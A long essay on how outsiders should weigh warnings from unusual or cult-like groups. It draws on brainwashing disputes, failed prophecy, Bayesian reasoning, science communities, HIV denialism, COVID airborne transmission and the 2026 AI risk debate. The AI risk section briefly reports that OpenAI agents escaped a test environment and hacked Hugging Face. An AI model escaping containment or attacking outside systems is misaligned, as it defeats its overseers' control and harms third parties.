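The dispute reached the American Psychological Association, which in 1983 approved a task force on deceptive and indirect persuasion. Margaret Singer, a psychologist and well-known critic of cults, led it, and Michael Langone, who later helped design the abuse scale, was also a member. Singer and others had testified in lawsuits against new religions. Massimo Introvigne, an Italian scholar and a leading critic of their theories, complains in *Liar, Liar* that such witnesses presented these theories as generally accepted science.

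According to Thomas (1986) in *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986*, members of the association's board for social and ethical questions at first had positive to mixed views of the task force's report. After two outside experts and two board members reviewed it, the board rejected the report in May 1987. The board told the task force that the report lacked "scientific rigor" and an "evenhanded critical approach" (American Psychological Association, 1987).

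Scholars who defended new religions often cited the memo as the profession's final rejection of brainwashing. *Mind Control in New Religious Movements*, which argues the opposing side, objects that they left out the board's statement that it did not have enough information to take a position. That spring, the American Psychological Association had already voted narrowly to withdraw from a court brief it had joined in a case between former members and the Unification Church. It later explained that it withdrew partly because the board had not yet finished with the report. The board rejected one report, but it neither endorsed nor refuted the idea that some groups manipulate their members.

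### Does failed prophecy strengthen belief?

Cults also have a reputation for believing more firmly after events have proved them wrong. If they do, an outsider could learn very little from a group's confidence in its warning. Much of this reputation comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and paid observers secretly joined the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that aliens sent her messages. She expected a great flood on December 21, 1954, and thought flying saucers would rescue her group just before it.

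When neither came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, the committed members kept their faith and began seeking publicity and converts, which they had mostly avoided before. Festinger used the episode to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, in which people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions, and try to reduce the conflict.

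In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), the independent scholar Thomas Kelly compares *When Prophecy Fails* with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with UFO magazines of the time. He concludes that the book's central claims are false and that the three psychologists who wrote it knew they were.

His evidence is strongest on recruiting. Months before the flood was due, Martin said aliens had told her to spread the news. Her follower Charles Laughead, a doctor, had written to more than fifty editors and publishers, and a magazine had printed his letters. Festinger and Schachter's notes describe "real proselytizing" of five visiting teenagers before the flood date. The psychologists also interpreted similar events differently. In early December Martin spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a salesman of cemetery plots, and they treated this as part of a period with little recruiting.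 After the aliens first failed to arrive when expected, she spent an hour and a half with an Air Force sergeant, and the psychologists used this to show how much energy the group now put into recruiting.

The researchers also influenced the group. Kelly names eight members of the research team who joined it. The book counts 33 people who attended meetings in one of the group's two main locations, only eight of them heavily committed. One observer won the group's trust by inventing a dream in which a shining man rescued her from a flood. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to arrive, he criticized her first explanation and walked out. He then came back and declared that his doubts were gone, and she began writing the message about the canceled flood. The most famous example of a group rescuing its beliefs may therefore have depended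 on Riecken, a psychologist who was there to observe the group.

Kelly's claim that the group quickly abandoned its beliefs is less convincing. By his own account, Martin was still insisting after Christmas that aliens had hidden among the onlookers outside her house. He found no record that Laughead or his wife formally recanted. In 1955 Martin told a magazine editor that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. That withdrew the most testable part of the prophecy, but it could be an excuse that protected the rest. She continued to report messages from space for decades, and her followers published 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prophecy. She seems to have kept her belief in the aliens but given up the flood prophecy.

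Other researchers found little sign that a failed prophecy makes groups recruit harder. An apocalyptic Pentecostal group, studied in 1962, did not start seeking converts after its prophecy failed. A Baha'i sect became smaller and less enthusiastic after its prophecy failed. Two studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses, who have expected the end of the world several times, found that failed dates hurt recruiting.

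Some scholars of religion make a more modest claim, that most groups survive a failed prophecy. In 1985 J. Gordon Melton wrote that such tests tend to strengthen religious groups, and Lorne Dawson concluded in 1999 that many survive. Kelly answers that surviving groups are much easier to find and study than those that fell apart. Kelly reports that two of the five groups Melton offered as survivors dissolved immediately, one lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to another.

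A group can survive a failed prophecy, especially if its members have other beliefs and friendships to hold it together. The Jehovah's Witnesses did, and so did some of William Miller's followers, who had expected Christ to return in 1844 and later founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church. But there is little evidence that failure itself strengthens belief. Cognitive dissonance theory doesn't depend on Martin's group, because psychologists have tested it mainly in laboratories. A missed date refutes the prediction and damages the group's track record, as it would any other forecaster's.

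A failed prophecy doesn't refute a group's other claims. Ellen White, who helped found the Seventh-day Adventists, had followed William Miller, who wrongly predicted that Christ would return by 1844. In the 1860s she warned that tobacco was a poison, almost a century before researchers established that smoking causes lung cancer.

### From the group to the claim

Rejecting a claim only because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Dreams are a poor source of chemistry, but other chemists could test the structure, so the dream soon stopped mattering.

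The origin of a claim matters when the only evidence for it is somebody's word. Hume's test is to consider how likely the group would be to give the warning if it were false. Many high-control groups would be very likely to, because fear keeps members from leaving. Hassan found that one of the statements most closely tied to authoritarian control was that anyone who deviated from the group's techniques would suffer a terrible fate. A warning about a danger that people can escape only by joining or obeying the group therefore has a likelihood ratio near 1.

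Punishing dissent also makes agreement among members less informative. Suppose that twenty members understand the evidence for a warning and that, if it is wrong, each has a 10 percent chance of noticing the mistake. In an open group, anyone who notices says so. The chance that all twenty stay silent about a false warning is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

If nobody objects to true warnings, this silence has a likelihood ratio of about 8 in the warning's favor. Now suppose that the group punishes critics, and only one in twenty of those who notice a mistake dares to mention it. Each member then has a 0.5 percent chance of objecting, and the chance of silence is

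0.995²⁰ ≈ 90%

The likelihood ratio falls to 1.1, so the group's unanimous agreement is almost no evidence for its warning. But the agreement doesn't make the warning any less likely.

The checklists can therefore help an outsider if he picks out the signs that affect testimony:

| Sign | What it means for the group's word |
|---|---|
| Leaders dictate members' sex lives | Very little, although it may be a serious harm |
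| The group punishes critical questions | Members' agreement counts for little |
| Members may lie to outsiders to advance the group's aims | Outsiders should not rely on facts that only members report |
| Members expect damnation if they leave | The group has a reason to frighten people |
| Members think they are an elite | Little, because many accurate groups are also proud of themselves |

Heaven's Gate, an American group led by Marshall Applewhite, had most of these signs. Its members cut themselves off from their families, took new names and dressed alike. They warned that the Earth was about to be "recycled" and that the only escape was to leave with a spacecraft following the comet Hale-Bopp. Thirty-nine of them, including Applewhite, killed themselves near San Diego in March 1997, believing that this would let them board the spacecraft.

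Only Applewhite's teaching supported the idea that the Earth was about to be recycled, so outsiders could reasonably dismiss it without an investigation. But anyone with a good telescope could check the claim about the spacecraft. An amateur astronomer had photographed a bright object near the comet the previous November, and professional astronomers identified it as an ordinary star. Members of the group reportedly bought a telescope and returned it because it did not show the spacecraft.

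Aum Shinrikyo shows why people need to separate a group's data from its interpretation. The Japanese group's leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that Armageddon was coming. On January 1, 1995, a newspaper reported that police had found traces left by the nerve gas sarin near one of the group's compounds. Aum announced that outsiders had attacked it with poison gas. The traces were real, but they came from Aum's own production. Someone who distrusted everything the group said might have wrongly concluded that there was no gas. On March 20, Aum members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

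### The hospital that Scientologists accused

From 1963 to 1979, the psychiatrist Harry Bailey and his colleagues at Chelmsford Private Hospital in Sydney used barbiturates to keep patients unconscious for days or weeks. They gave this "deep sleep therapy" for depression, addiction and other conditions, often with electric shocks and sometimes without the patient's consent. The Citizens Committee on Human Rights, part of an international campaign against psychiatry founded by the Church of Scientology, called for an inquiry.

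Scientology was about as bad a source as a warning could have. Many of Hassan's respondents had belonged to it, and he cites it as a group that makes leaving expensive by billing departing staff for services they have received. The Australian state of Victoria banned it in 1965 after an official inquiry condemned it. It also had a strong interest in attacking psychiatry, which it regards as evil, because it sells its own alternative. Its campaign even blames psychiatrists for the Holocaust.

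But the committee also had hospital records, which a nurse, Rosa Nicholson, had copied and passed on. In 1980 television journalists reported on the deaths, and a former patient, Barry Hart, won damages in court. Bailey killed himself in 1985 and left a note blaming the Scientologists. New South Wales appointed a royal commission in 1988, and in 1990 it attributed 24 deaths to the treatment. Roughly 1,100 people had received it, so about one in fifty died of it.

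The commission reported more than ten years after the hospital stopped the treatment. The delay probably caused few deaths, but it left survivors and families waiting for an official explanation.

Suppose an official in the late 1970s had put the odds that Chelmsford was killing patients at 1 to 1,000. Scientologists would have accused almost any psychiatric hospital, so their accusation alone should not have changed his estimate. But the copied records showed a run of deaths. If such a run was 10,000 times as likely at a dangerous hospital as at a safe one, the records should have raised his odds to 10 to 1, no matter who gave them to him.

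That figure assumes that the campaigners had not picked the worst hospital they could find. If they had searched a hundred hospitals, they would have been about a hundred times as likely to find a suspicious run of deaths by chance. The likelihood ratio would then be only about 100, and the odds of danger 1 to 10, or about 9 percent. That is still easily enough to justify investigating a treatment that might be killing people. An outsider should make the same correction for any group looking for evidence against an enemy, including respectable ones.

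The official would also have had to consider forgery, since a group that accepts lying to outsiders may invent evidence. He could have checked the claims without trusting a Scientologist by comparing the copies with death certificates and the hospital's own files, and by asking doctors at other hospitals how often their patients died.

Evidence can make up for a group's bad reputation only if outsiders can examine it. If the committee had claimed to have records of deaths but refused to show them, the official would have had only its word, and the signs of a high-control group would have been a good reason to discount it. Confirming the deaths also did not support the group's other beliefs. The royal commission found that one treatment at one hospital had killed people, which is not evidence that psychiatrists caused the Holocaust.

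## What does an epistemically healthy community look like?

A group can treat its members kindly, score low on every cult checklist, and still be wrong about nearly everything. An outsider deciding how much weight to give the group's agreement needs to know how it handles evidence and criticism. Sociologists and philosophers have proposed several signs that a community handles both well.

### Rules for arguing

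Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, described four norms that he thought scientists felt bound by. Universalism means that they judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. "Communism", by which he meant common ownership, means that they share their findings instead of keeping them secret. Disinterestedness means that they answer to one another for their results, and organized skepticism means that they withhold judgment until they have examined the evidence, even on subjects that other people consider sacred.

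Merton was writing when Nazi physicists were praising "Aryan" science over everyone else's. His norm of universalism forbids that, and it also forbids rejecting a claim because the speaker is odd. The committee that turned down Lord Rayleigh's paper because it took him for a crank broke this norm.

Merton attributed the rarity of scientific fraud to checking by fellow experts, not to unusual honesty among scientists. This control weakens when scientists mainly address the public, which can't check their results and may not be able to tell science from doctrine that only sounds scientific. An outsider can therefore ask whether a group takes its claims to people who can refute them. Merton was too optimistic about how fast the checking works, though. *The Lancet* took twelve years to retract Andrew Wakefield's paper on the MMR vaccine.

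The philosopher Helen Longino turned the question from individual scientists to the community. She argues that data never support a theory without background assumptions, and that people rarely notice their own. Only critics who don't share the assumptions are likely to find them. In Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, she gives four conditions for such criticism to work:

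1. The community has venues where members can criticize one another.
2. Its beliefs change over time in response to the criticism (she calls this uptake).
3. It has public standards that critics can appeal to.
4. Everyone starts with equal intellectual authority, but people can lose it by failing to respond to criticism. She calls this "tempered equality".

In *Inclusion and Objectivity*, Levisohn (2001) tested an earlier version of these conditions on the scientists who denied that HIV causes AIDS. He objected that if shutting out dissenters makes a community less objective, then AIDS researchers became less objective by ignoring people who were wrong. He added that a theory is correct because of how the world is, not because its supporters are inclusive.

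Levisohn's second point is right, but an outsider can still use the conditions as evidence, because a community that answers its critics is more likely to have found its mistakes. The word "tempered" deals with much of his first point, because a critic who ignores every reply loses his claim to more replies. Somebody still has to judge whether the critic ignored the replies or had a good answer to them, and the community he is criticizing may not be the best judge.

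### Missing voices and discredited voices

*Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen, 2018) distinguishes two reasons objections may have little effect on a community. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear from people who disagree, often by accident. Someone whose friends are all professors of aesthetics might learn about every new development in opera but miss that his country is sliding into fascism. In an echo chamber, members hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. Telling people what they have missed can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber.

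A leader who teaches that outsiders will call the group mad gains authority each time one does. A group can also explain away evidence against its beliefs. In 2016 a man with a rifle entered a Washington pizza restaurant to free children because members of an online forum believed a ring of politicians was holding them there. He found no children and gave himself up, and members of the forum decided that he was a paid actor.

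Suppose a group's leader predicts that outsiders will deny the group's bizarre claim, and they do. Outsiders would deny the claim if it were false, and according to the leader they would also deny it if it were true. Their denial then has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so by Bayes' rule it should not make members more confident.

Agreement inside a bubble is also weaker evidence than it seems. Nguyen imagines someone who trusts certain people about nutrition because they share his enthusiasm for the Paleo diet, and who is then reassured that they all agree. They may have reached their opinions independently, but he guaranteed their agreement by choosing them for it.

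Distrust of outsiders is not always a bad sign. An anti-Nazi in 1930s Germany would have been right to think that most people around him were unreliable. *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* (2022) argues more strictly that bubbles and echo chambers are always bad for their members' knowledge and that members should try to escape. For an outsider judging a group, it matters more whether the group distrusts particular people for reasons he can check or distrusts everybody who disagrees.

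### Who stays to hear the whole argument

Suppose a group passes these tests, and its members point out that nearly everyone who has studied their argument closely agrees with it. The economist Philip Trammell explained in a blog post why this agreement may be very weak evidence. People who find the first arguments for a strange claim weak usually stop listening, so only those who liked the first arguments hear the next ones. After a few rounds of this, the people who know the argument best are nearly all believers, whether or not the claim is true.

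Suppose 1,000 people hear the first of four rounds of argument. A hundred of them like this kind of reasoning and accept each round 90 percent of the time, whether or not the claim is true. The other 900 accept each round 30 percent of the time if the claim is true and 20 percent if it is false. Anyone who rejects a round leaves.

| | If the claim is false | If the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the first round | 270 | 360 |
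| Stayed to hear all four rounds | 80 | 97 |
| Believers among those who heard all four | 67 (84%) | 73 (75%) |

Agreement among the best-informed listeners is slightly higher when the claim is false, because a true claim keeps more of the hard-to-please listeners until the last round, where some reject it. The whole crowd's reactions to the first round are a better guide to whether the claim is true, although few people would think to ask a crowd that knows so little.

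The effect is stronger when the argument is a long chain of plausible steps. If nine out of ten people accept each of ten steps, and their reactions are independent, only about 35 percent accept them all. The other 65 percent object to different steps, and nine out of ten people think any particular objection is mistaken. Believers can truthfully report that most people reject each skeptic's objection, although most people also reject the argument.

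If a claim sounds ridiculous or its advocate is rude, the most capable critics may leave after the first sentence. Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley suggested in 2012 that email swindlers claim to be from Nigeria because the familiar story drives off everyone except the most gullible. A sincere group can also end up with a gullible audience without intending to.

In a survey of philosophers published in 2009, about 72 percent of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned toward belief in God, against about 15 percent of all respondents. exapologist (2012), in *Quick Links*, describes a debate about whether non-specialists should defer to the specialists. The main objection was that believers are more likely to choose the subject. Nobody can tell from the 72 percent alone how much of it comes from this self-selection and how much from the arguments.

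In *But have they engaged with the arguments*, a discussion of Trammell's post on the web forum LessWrong, one reader says that many critics do engage but do it badly, which makes him take them less seriously. Another agrees that bad objections are some evidence for the argument. But they are weak evidence if the people who would have made good objections lost interest early. A group that wanted to judge the argument better could pay randomly chosen competent people to sit through every round of the debate and report what they thought.

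### Can scientists talk to one another too much?

Longino's conditions suggest that more discussion is always better. The philosopher Kevin Zollman found an exception with a simple model. In his example, four medical researchers put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. Each works on the treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but both experiments happen to give a discouraging result, which occurs 40 percent of the time with a better treatment and 60 percent of the time with a worse one.

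If all four researchers see both results, each multiplies her odds by (40/60)², or 4/9. The most optimistic researcher's confidence in the new treatment falls from 66 to 46 percent, so nobody tests it again and the group never learns of its mistake. This much bad luck happens 16 percent of the time. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have given the treatment a 56 percent chance and tried it again.

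In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman ran 10,000 computer simulations for each of several networks of researchers. In the "cycle", each researcher sees the results of two neighbors, and in the "complete" network everyone sees all results. The cycle settled on the better treatment more often at every size he tried, but took much longer. With few connections, a run of bad results discourages only a few people, and the others go on testing.

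The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how research on stomach ulcers may have settled on the wrong cause too quickly. Doctors gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers and blamed acid, until a new staining method showed the bacteria. If the case for acid had spread more slowly, someone might have kept working on bacteria long enough to find better evidence.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with other settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* They found that sparse networks did better only with few researchers, small trials and nearly equal treatments. Otherwise they were just slower. In Zollman's version, the old treatment worked 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent. A trial of 1,000 patients would make such a treatment look worse than the old one about 46 percent of the time. If the new treatment worked 55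 percent of the time, that would happen less than 0.1 percent of the time.

Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, accepts that there is no simple answer to whether more connections help. Variety of opinion helps on hard problems and makes little difference on easy ones. In several laboratory experiments, groups solved difficult search problems better when their members saw less of one another's work, but researchers have not tested many of the models' other predictions.

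He also describes how a group can go wrong even with plenty of discussion. People take turns drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing whether they think it holds more red or more blue. Suppose you are fourth and draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said "red". The first must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels your evidence, and the second probably leaned the same way, so you say "red" too. So does everybody after you, whatever they draw. Each person has reasoned correctly, but the group may be wrong because the later announcements add almost no information. Something similar could happen if the first experts to hear a strange warning dismiss it and the rest sensibly follow them. In experiments, people who ignored the others and went by their own marbles sometimes corrected the group's mistake.

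To an outsider, a lone researcher who keeps testing an unpopular idea is a sign of a healthy community, but that doesn't make the idea more likely to be true.

### Reading a consensus from citations

In a 2010 paper, the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman tried to measure scientific consensus without having to understand the science, by mapping which articles on a question cited which others. When scientists disagree, the articles fall into camps that mostly cite their own side, and as a consensus forms, the camps dissolve.

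A statistic called modularity measures how divided such a network is. It is the share of citations that stay within the camps, minus the share that would stay there by chance. Suppose two camps of equal size exchange 500 citations, and 450 stay within a camp. Half would stay there by chance, so the modularity is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If 300 stay within a camp, it falls to 0.1. Larger networks tend to have higher modularity anyway, so Shwed and Bearman corrected for size.

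They first tried the method on settled questions, including whether smoking causes cancer (it does) and whether coffee does (it does not). They then applied it to two questions the public was still arguing about, whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether vaccines cause autism. In some scientific disputes, scientists answered the old questions and moved on to new ones, while in others they kept returning to the same question. Vaccines and autism belonged to a third kind, in which scientists had never been seriously divided, despite the public controversy.

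Measuring modularity helps an outsider recognize a false impression of debate. But modularity measures agreement, so a marble game in which everybody says "red" would score as a perfect consensus. The method also needs a large body of articles, which a new warning doesn't have.

### The scientists who denied that HIV causes AIDS

Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, had helped identify the first known cancer gene and belonged to the US National Academy of Sciences. In 1987 he argued in the journal *Cancer Research* that HIV was harmless because it infected too few immune cells and took too long to make people ill. He later blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and on AZT, the first drug doctors used to treat the disease.

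These were reasonable questions in 1987, and researchers tested them. People with hemophilia, whose blood doesn't clot properly, provided a good comparison because many had caught HIV from clotting treatments and few used recreational drugs. British researchers followed men with severe hemophilia and reported in 1995 that those without HIV died at a steady rate of 8 per 1,000 a year. Among those with HIV, the rate had reached 81 per 1,000 by the early 1990s. Duesberg blamed the treatments, and he did not change his mind after doctors began to use combinations of drugs designed to block HIV in 1996 and the American death rate from AIDS fell by almost half in a year.

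In 1993 John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, refused to give Duesberg an automatic right of reply, complaining that Duesberg treated every unanswered question as proof and dismissed evidence against his own theory. This complaint is close to Longino's reason for withdrawing equal standing.

Thabo Mbeki, the president of South Africa, took the dissidents seriously, and in 2000 he put Duesberg and several others on an advisory panel with mainstream scientists. Levisohn thought in 2001 that Mbeki had given way under international pressure, but Mbeki's government kept delaying treatment. It resisted giving pregnant women a drug that protects their babies until a court ordered it to, and it started a national treatment program only after a cabinet decision in late 2003.

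Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that these delays caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005, and 35,000 HIV infections in babies. They compared the number of people treated with the number the country could feasibly have treated. The economist Nicoli Nattrass reached a similar figure, 343,000 deaths from 1999 through 2007, by comparing the country with the Western Cape, a province that used the drugs sooner. Both estimates measure the effect of the government's policy, which had other causes besides Duesberg's theory.

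### The scientists who warned that COVID-19 was airborne

On March 28, 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) tweeted, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It said the virus traveled mainly in droplets too heavy to hang in the air, and treated the contrary claim as misinformation. Days later, Lidia Morawska, an Australian physicist who studies airborne particles, and 35 other scientists asked the WHO to reconsider.

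Scientists who argued that COVID-19 was airborne pointed to a choir rehearsal in Washington State. On March 10, 61 singers, one of whom had symptoms, rehearsed indoors for two and a half hours. Fifty-three fell ill and two died. The singers had also sat close together and shared snacks, so the outbreak did not prove that the virus spread through the air. The WHO's advisers, most of them specialists in hospital infection control, had reasonable doubts. COVID-19 was much less contagious than measles, which is airborne, and ordinary surgical masks seemed to protect hospital staff fairly well. Scientists who thought the virus was airborne answered that tuberculosis is also airborne and spreads slowly.

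Part of the disagreement was about physics. Official guidance treated particles larger than 5 micrometers as droplets that fall to the ground within a meter or so. In still air, a particle of that size takes about half an hour to fall from head height to the floor. It would have to be about 100 micrometers wide to fall in five or six seconds. Linsey Marr, an American engineer, and her colleagues traced the mistake to older research on tuberculosis. Later writers had confused the size that can reach deep into the lungs, roughly 5 micrometers, with the size that stays in the air.

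In July 2020, Morawska and the American physician Donald Milton published an appeal in a medical journal with the support of 239 scientists. They admitted that the evidence for airborne infection was incomplete, but pointed out that so was the evidence for infection through large droplets and contaminated surfaces. They asked for better ventilation, air filters and less crowding. Three days later the WHO conceded that it could not rule out airborne infection in crowded indoor spaces. In the spring of 2021 the WHO and the CDC accepted that people catch COVID-19 by inhaling the virus, including at a distance. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much harm the delay caused.

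### Scoring the two groups

| Mark | AIDS dissidents | Airborne scientists | When an outsider could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Strong | Strong | At once, but no help |
| Published where experts could answer | Yes | Yes | At once, but no help |
| Same standard for their own theory | No | Yes | Within a few years, or by July 2020 |
| Took up criticism | No | Yes | By about 1995, or by July 2020 |
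| Explained opponents' views by | Often money from drug companies | Outdated assumptions | Within a few years, or by July 2020 |
| Drew support from independent fields | Little | A great deal | By July 2020 |

People usually check the first two marks, credentials and publication, but these could not separate the groups, whereas standards of evidence could. Duesberg wanted HIV to meet strict nineteenth-century rules for proving that a germ causes a disease, but accepted a loose association as evidence that drugs cause AIDS. Morawska and Milton applied the same standard to every route of infection and admitted that none fully met it. Anyone could see this difference by reading a few pages from each side, without knowing any virology.

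Uptake takes longer to judge, because critics have to reply and the group then has to respond. Nobody could have known in 1987 how Duesberg would take contrary evidence, but by the time Mbeki appointed his panel in 2000, people had had thirteen years to see.

These marks also apply to the people who dismiss unusual claims. AIDS researchers had tested Duesberg's ideas and could show their results. The WHO announced a "fact" on thin evidence, and few of its advisers knew much about how particles move through air. The WHO resembled a bubble more than an echo chamber, since it eventually listened to the physicists, but it took more than a year to change its advice fully.

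Duesberg's stubbornness might even have been useful in a laboratory. In Zollman's model, a group does better on a hard question if somebody keeps testing the unpopular answer. A scientist who does this risks mostly his own time, but Mbeki's government withheld drugs from dying people. The scientists who argued for airborne transmission were asking for something much less risky, which was to open windows.

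## What does the dispute over AI risk show about the heuristic?

No evidence has yet confirmed or refuted the warning that advanced artificial intelligence could kill or disempower humanity. People reject it for reasons familiar from older cases: it sounds like science fiction, the companies that make the technology may profit from the fear, and many of the first people to give the warning belong to an unusual community. The warning became front-page news in 2026, which makes it possible to observe how people use the weirdness heuristic before anyone knows whether the warning is correct.

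### A resignation in September

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the Associated Press reported (Huamani, 2026). He wrote on X that both companies were racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent.

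Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people better known than Coxon had already said much the same. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, and put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

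The audience had changed much more than the argument. Lichtenberg notes that Americans had turned against data centers earlier in the year, partly because they worried about their electricity bills. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, adds that OpenAI's AI agents had recently escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The escape is some evidence about whether people can control AI, but electricity bills are not.

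Lichtenberg also describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whatever the evidence. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. So neither Coxon's 100 million views nor the indifference Sharma met seven months earlier is evidence of whether either of them was right.

### "Science fiction"

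Some critics openly cite the strangeness of the warning as a reason to dismiss it. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, asks readers to imagine a government that neglects the risk of drones hitting airliners and pays "oddball drone bloggers" to study whether superintelligent dogs might sprout thumbs and fly drones into people. A caption calls this "basic bayesian inference". It would be if the two ideas were equally improbable, but nobody is trying to breed such dogs, while some of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence. They may fail, but listeners can't dismiss the idea as something a blogger made up. Greenwood's complaint about who should advise governments doesn't depend on the comparison and may still be right.

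"Science fiction" has been an unreliable label in the past. DuPont's chairman reportedly used it for the true warning about the ozone layer, and Canadian reviewers used it for the false one about polywater. The warning about AI did not originate in Hollywood either. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" might lead to "the extermination of the human race". *Facing AI extinction* (2023), written by an AI researcher, attributes the field's later indifference to several waves of hype that came to nothing, after which most researchers stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and were too quick to dismiss outsiders who did ask.

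Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) made a more careful case that the warning is speculative. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024, found 188 papers after removing duplicates, and kept the 81 that dealt mainly with existential risk from AI. At least two of the three read each paper. They found bold claims with little support, speculative calculations of tipping points, and many definitions of AI that assumed consciousness or feelings.

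That is a fair criticism of the 81 papers. But the three left out blogs, books and other unreviewed work, which they acknowledge dominate the debate, so they may have missed the best arguments as well as the worst. They also did their search before the incidents of 2026. The literature on a danger that nobody has observed yet is normally speculative, whether or not the danger is real. The warning about CFCs rested on laboratory measurements and computer models for eleven years before anyone reported the ozone hole.

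### Who profits from the fear?

Within a week of Coxon's post, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk had all urged a slowdown. In the Intercept article *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centers was growing. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the British science writer Philip Ball calls the danger a story the industry itself has imposed. He complains that journalists assumed the people making the technology must know best.

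Hume's test is to ask how likely these people would be to give the warning if it were false. The answer is unclear for chief executives, because a claim that a product could end the world may attract investors but also attracts regulators. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns. Anthropic went public in November, and according to the Associated Press the market valued it at about $1.75 trillion on the first day. Warnings about AI had evidently not scared investors away, so an executive's warning is weak evidence by itself.

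The charge fits Coxon less well. He left Anthropic two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still has interests of his own, since he holds equity in OpenAI and has become famous. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the extinction scenario an absurd fantasy in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), but he defended Coxon against false stories about his career. Marcus thinks Coxon can testify to what his colleagues believe, but that some of Coxon's claims about the future are speculation.

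People who reject the warning can also have a stake in the dispute. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues against it on behalf of Mechanize, whose critics say the company's work will destroy the world.

In a second article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. Some certainly have been, such as Hinton's 2016 claim that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. But forecasters have also badly underestimated AI, and an outsider needs a count of both kinds of mistake.

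Lennard mainly complains that talk of extinction is a convenient way for companies to avoid the harms AI already does. This complaint is about the effects of heeding the warning, not whether the warning is true. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this complaint in survey experiments with more than 10,000 British and American participants, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias. The experiments can't show whether politicians would also stay concerned about present harms.

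People also discount warnings about AI because of how the speakers behave. Wennerberg (2026) takes no position on whether the warnings are right in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* He says that most people who believed in a 10 percent chance of extinction would be frantic, whereas Hubinger mentioned it like "a fun little factoid". Members of the protest group Stop AI, who have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates, strike him as sincere but "a little bit mad". A listener who dismisses calm warnings as insincere and frantic ones as mad will reject both, so the speaker's manner can't be helping him judge whether a warning is true.

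### The community behind the warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the absurdity heuristic in 2007, is also the best-known person warning that superintelligence would kill everyone. The "rationalist" community formed around his essays on clear thinking and overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. Much of the writing on when to distrust a feeling of absurdity comes from these two groups, so the writers have a stake in whether that feeling is reliable.

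Torres (2026) calls effective altruism a cult in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, and Gyges (2026) says the same of the core of AI safety in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) asks why the public should trust a community with a history of abusive experiments.

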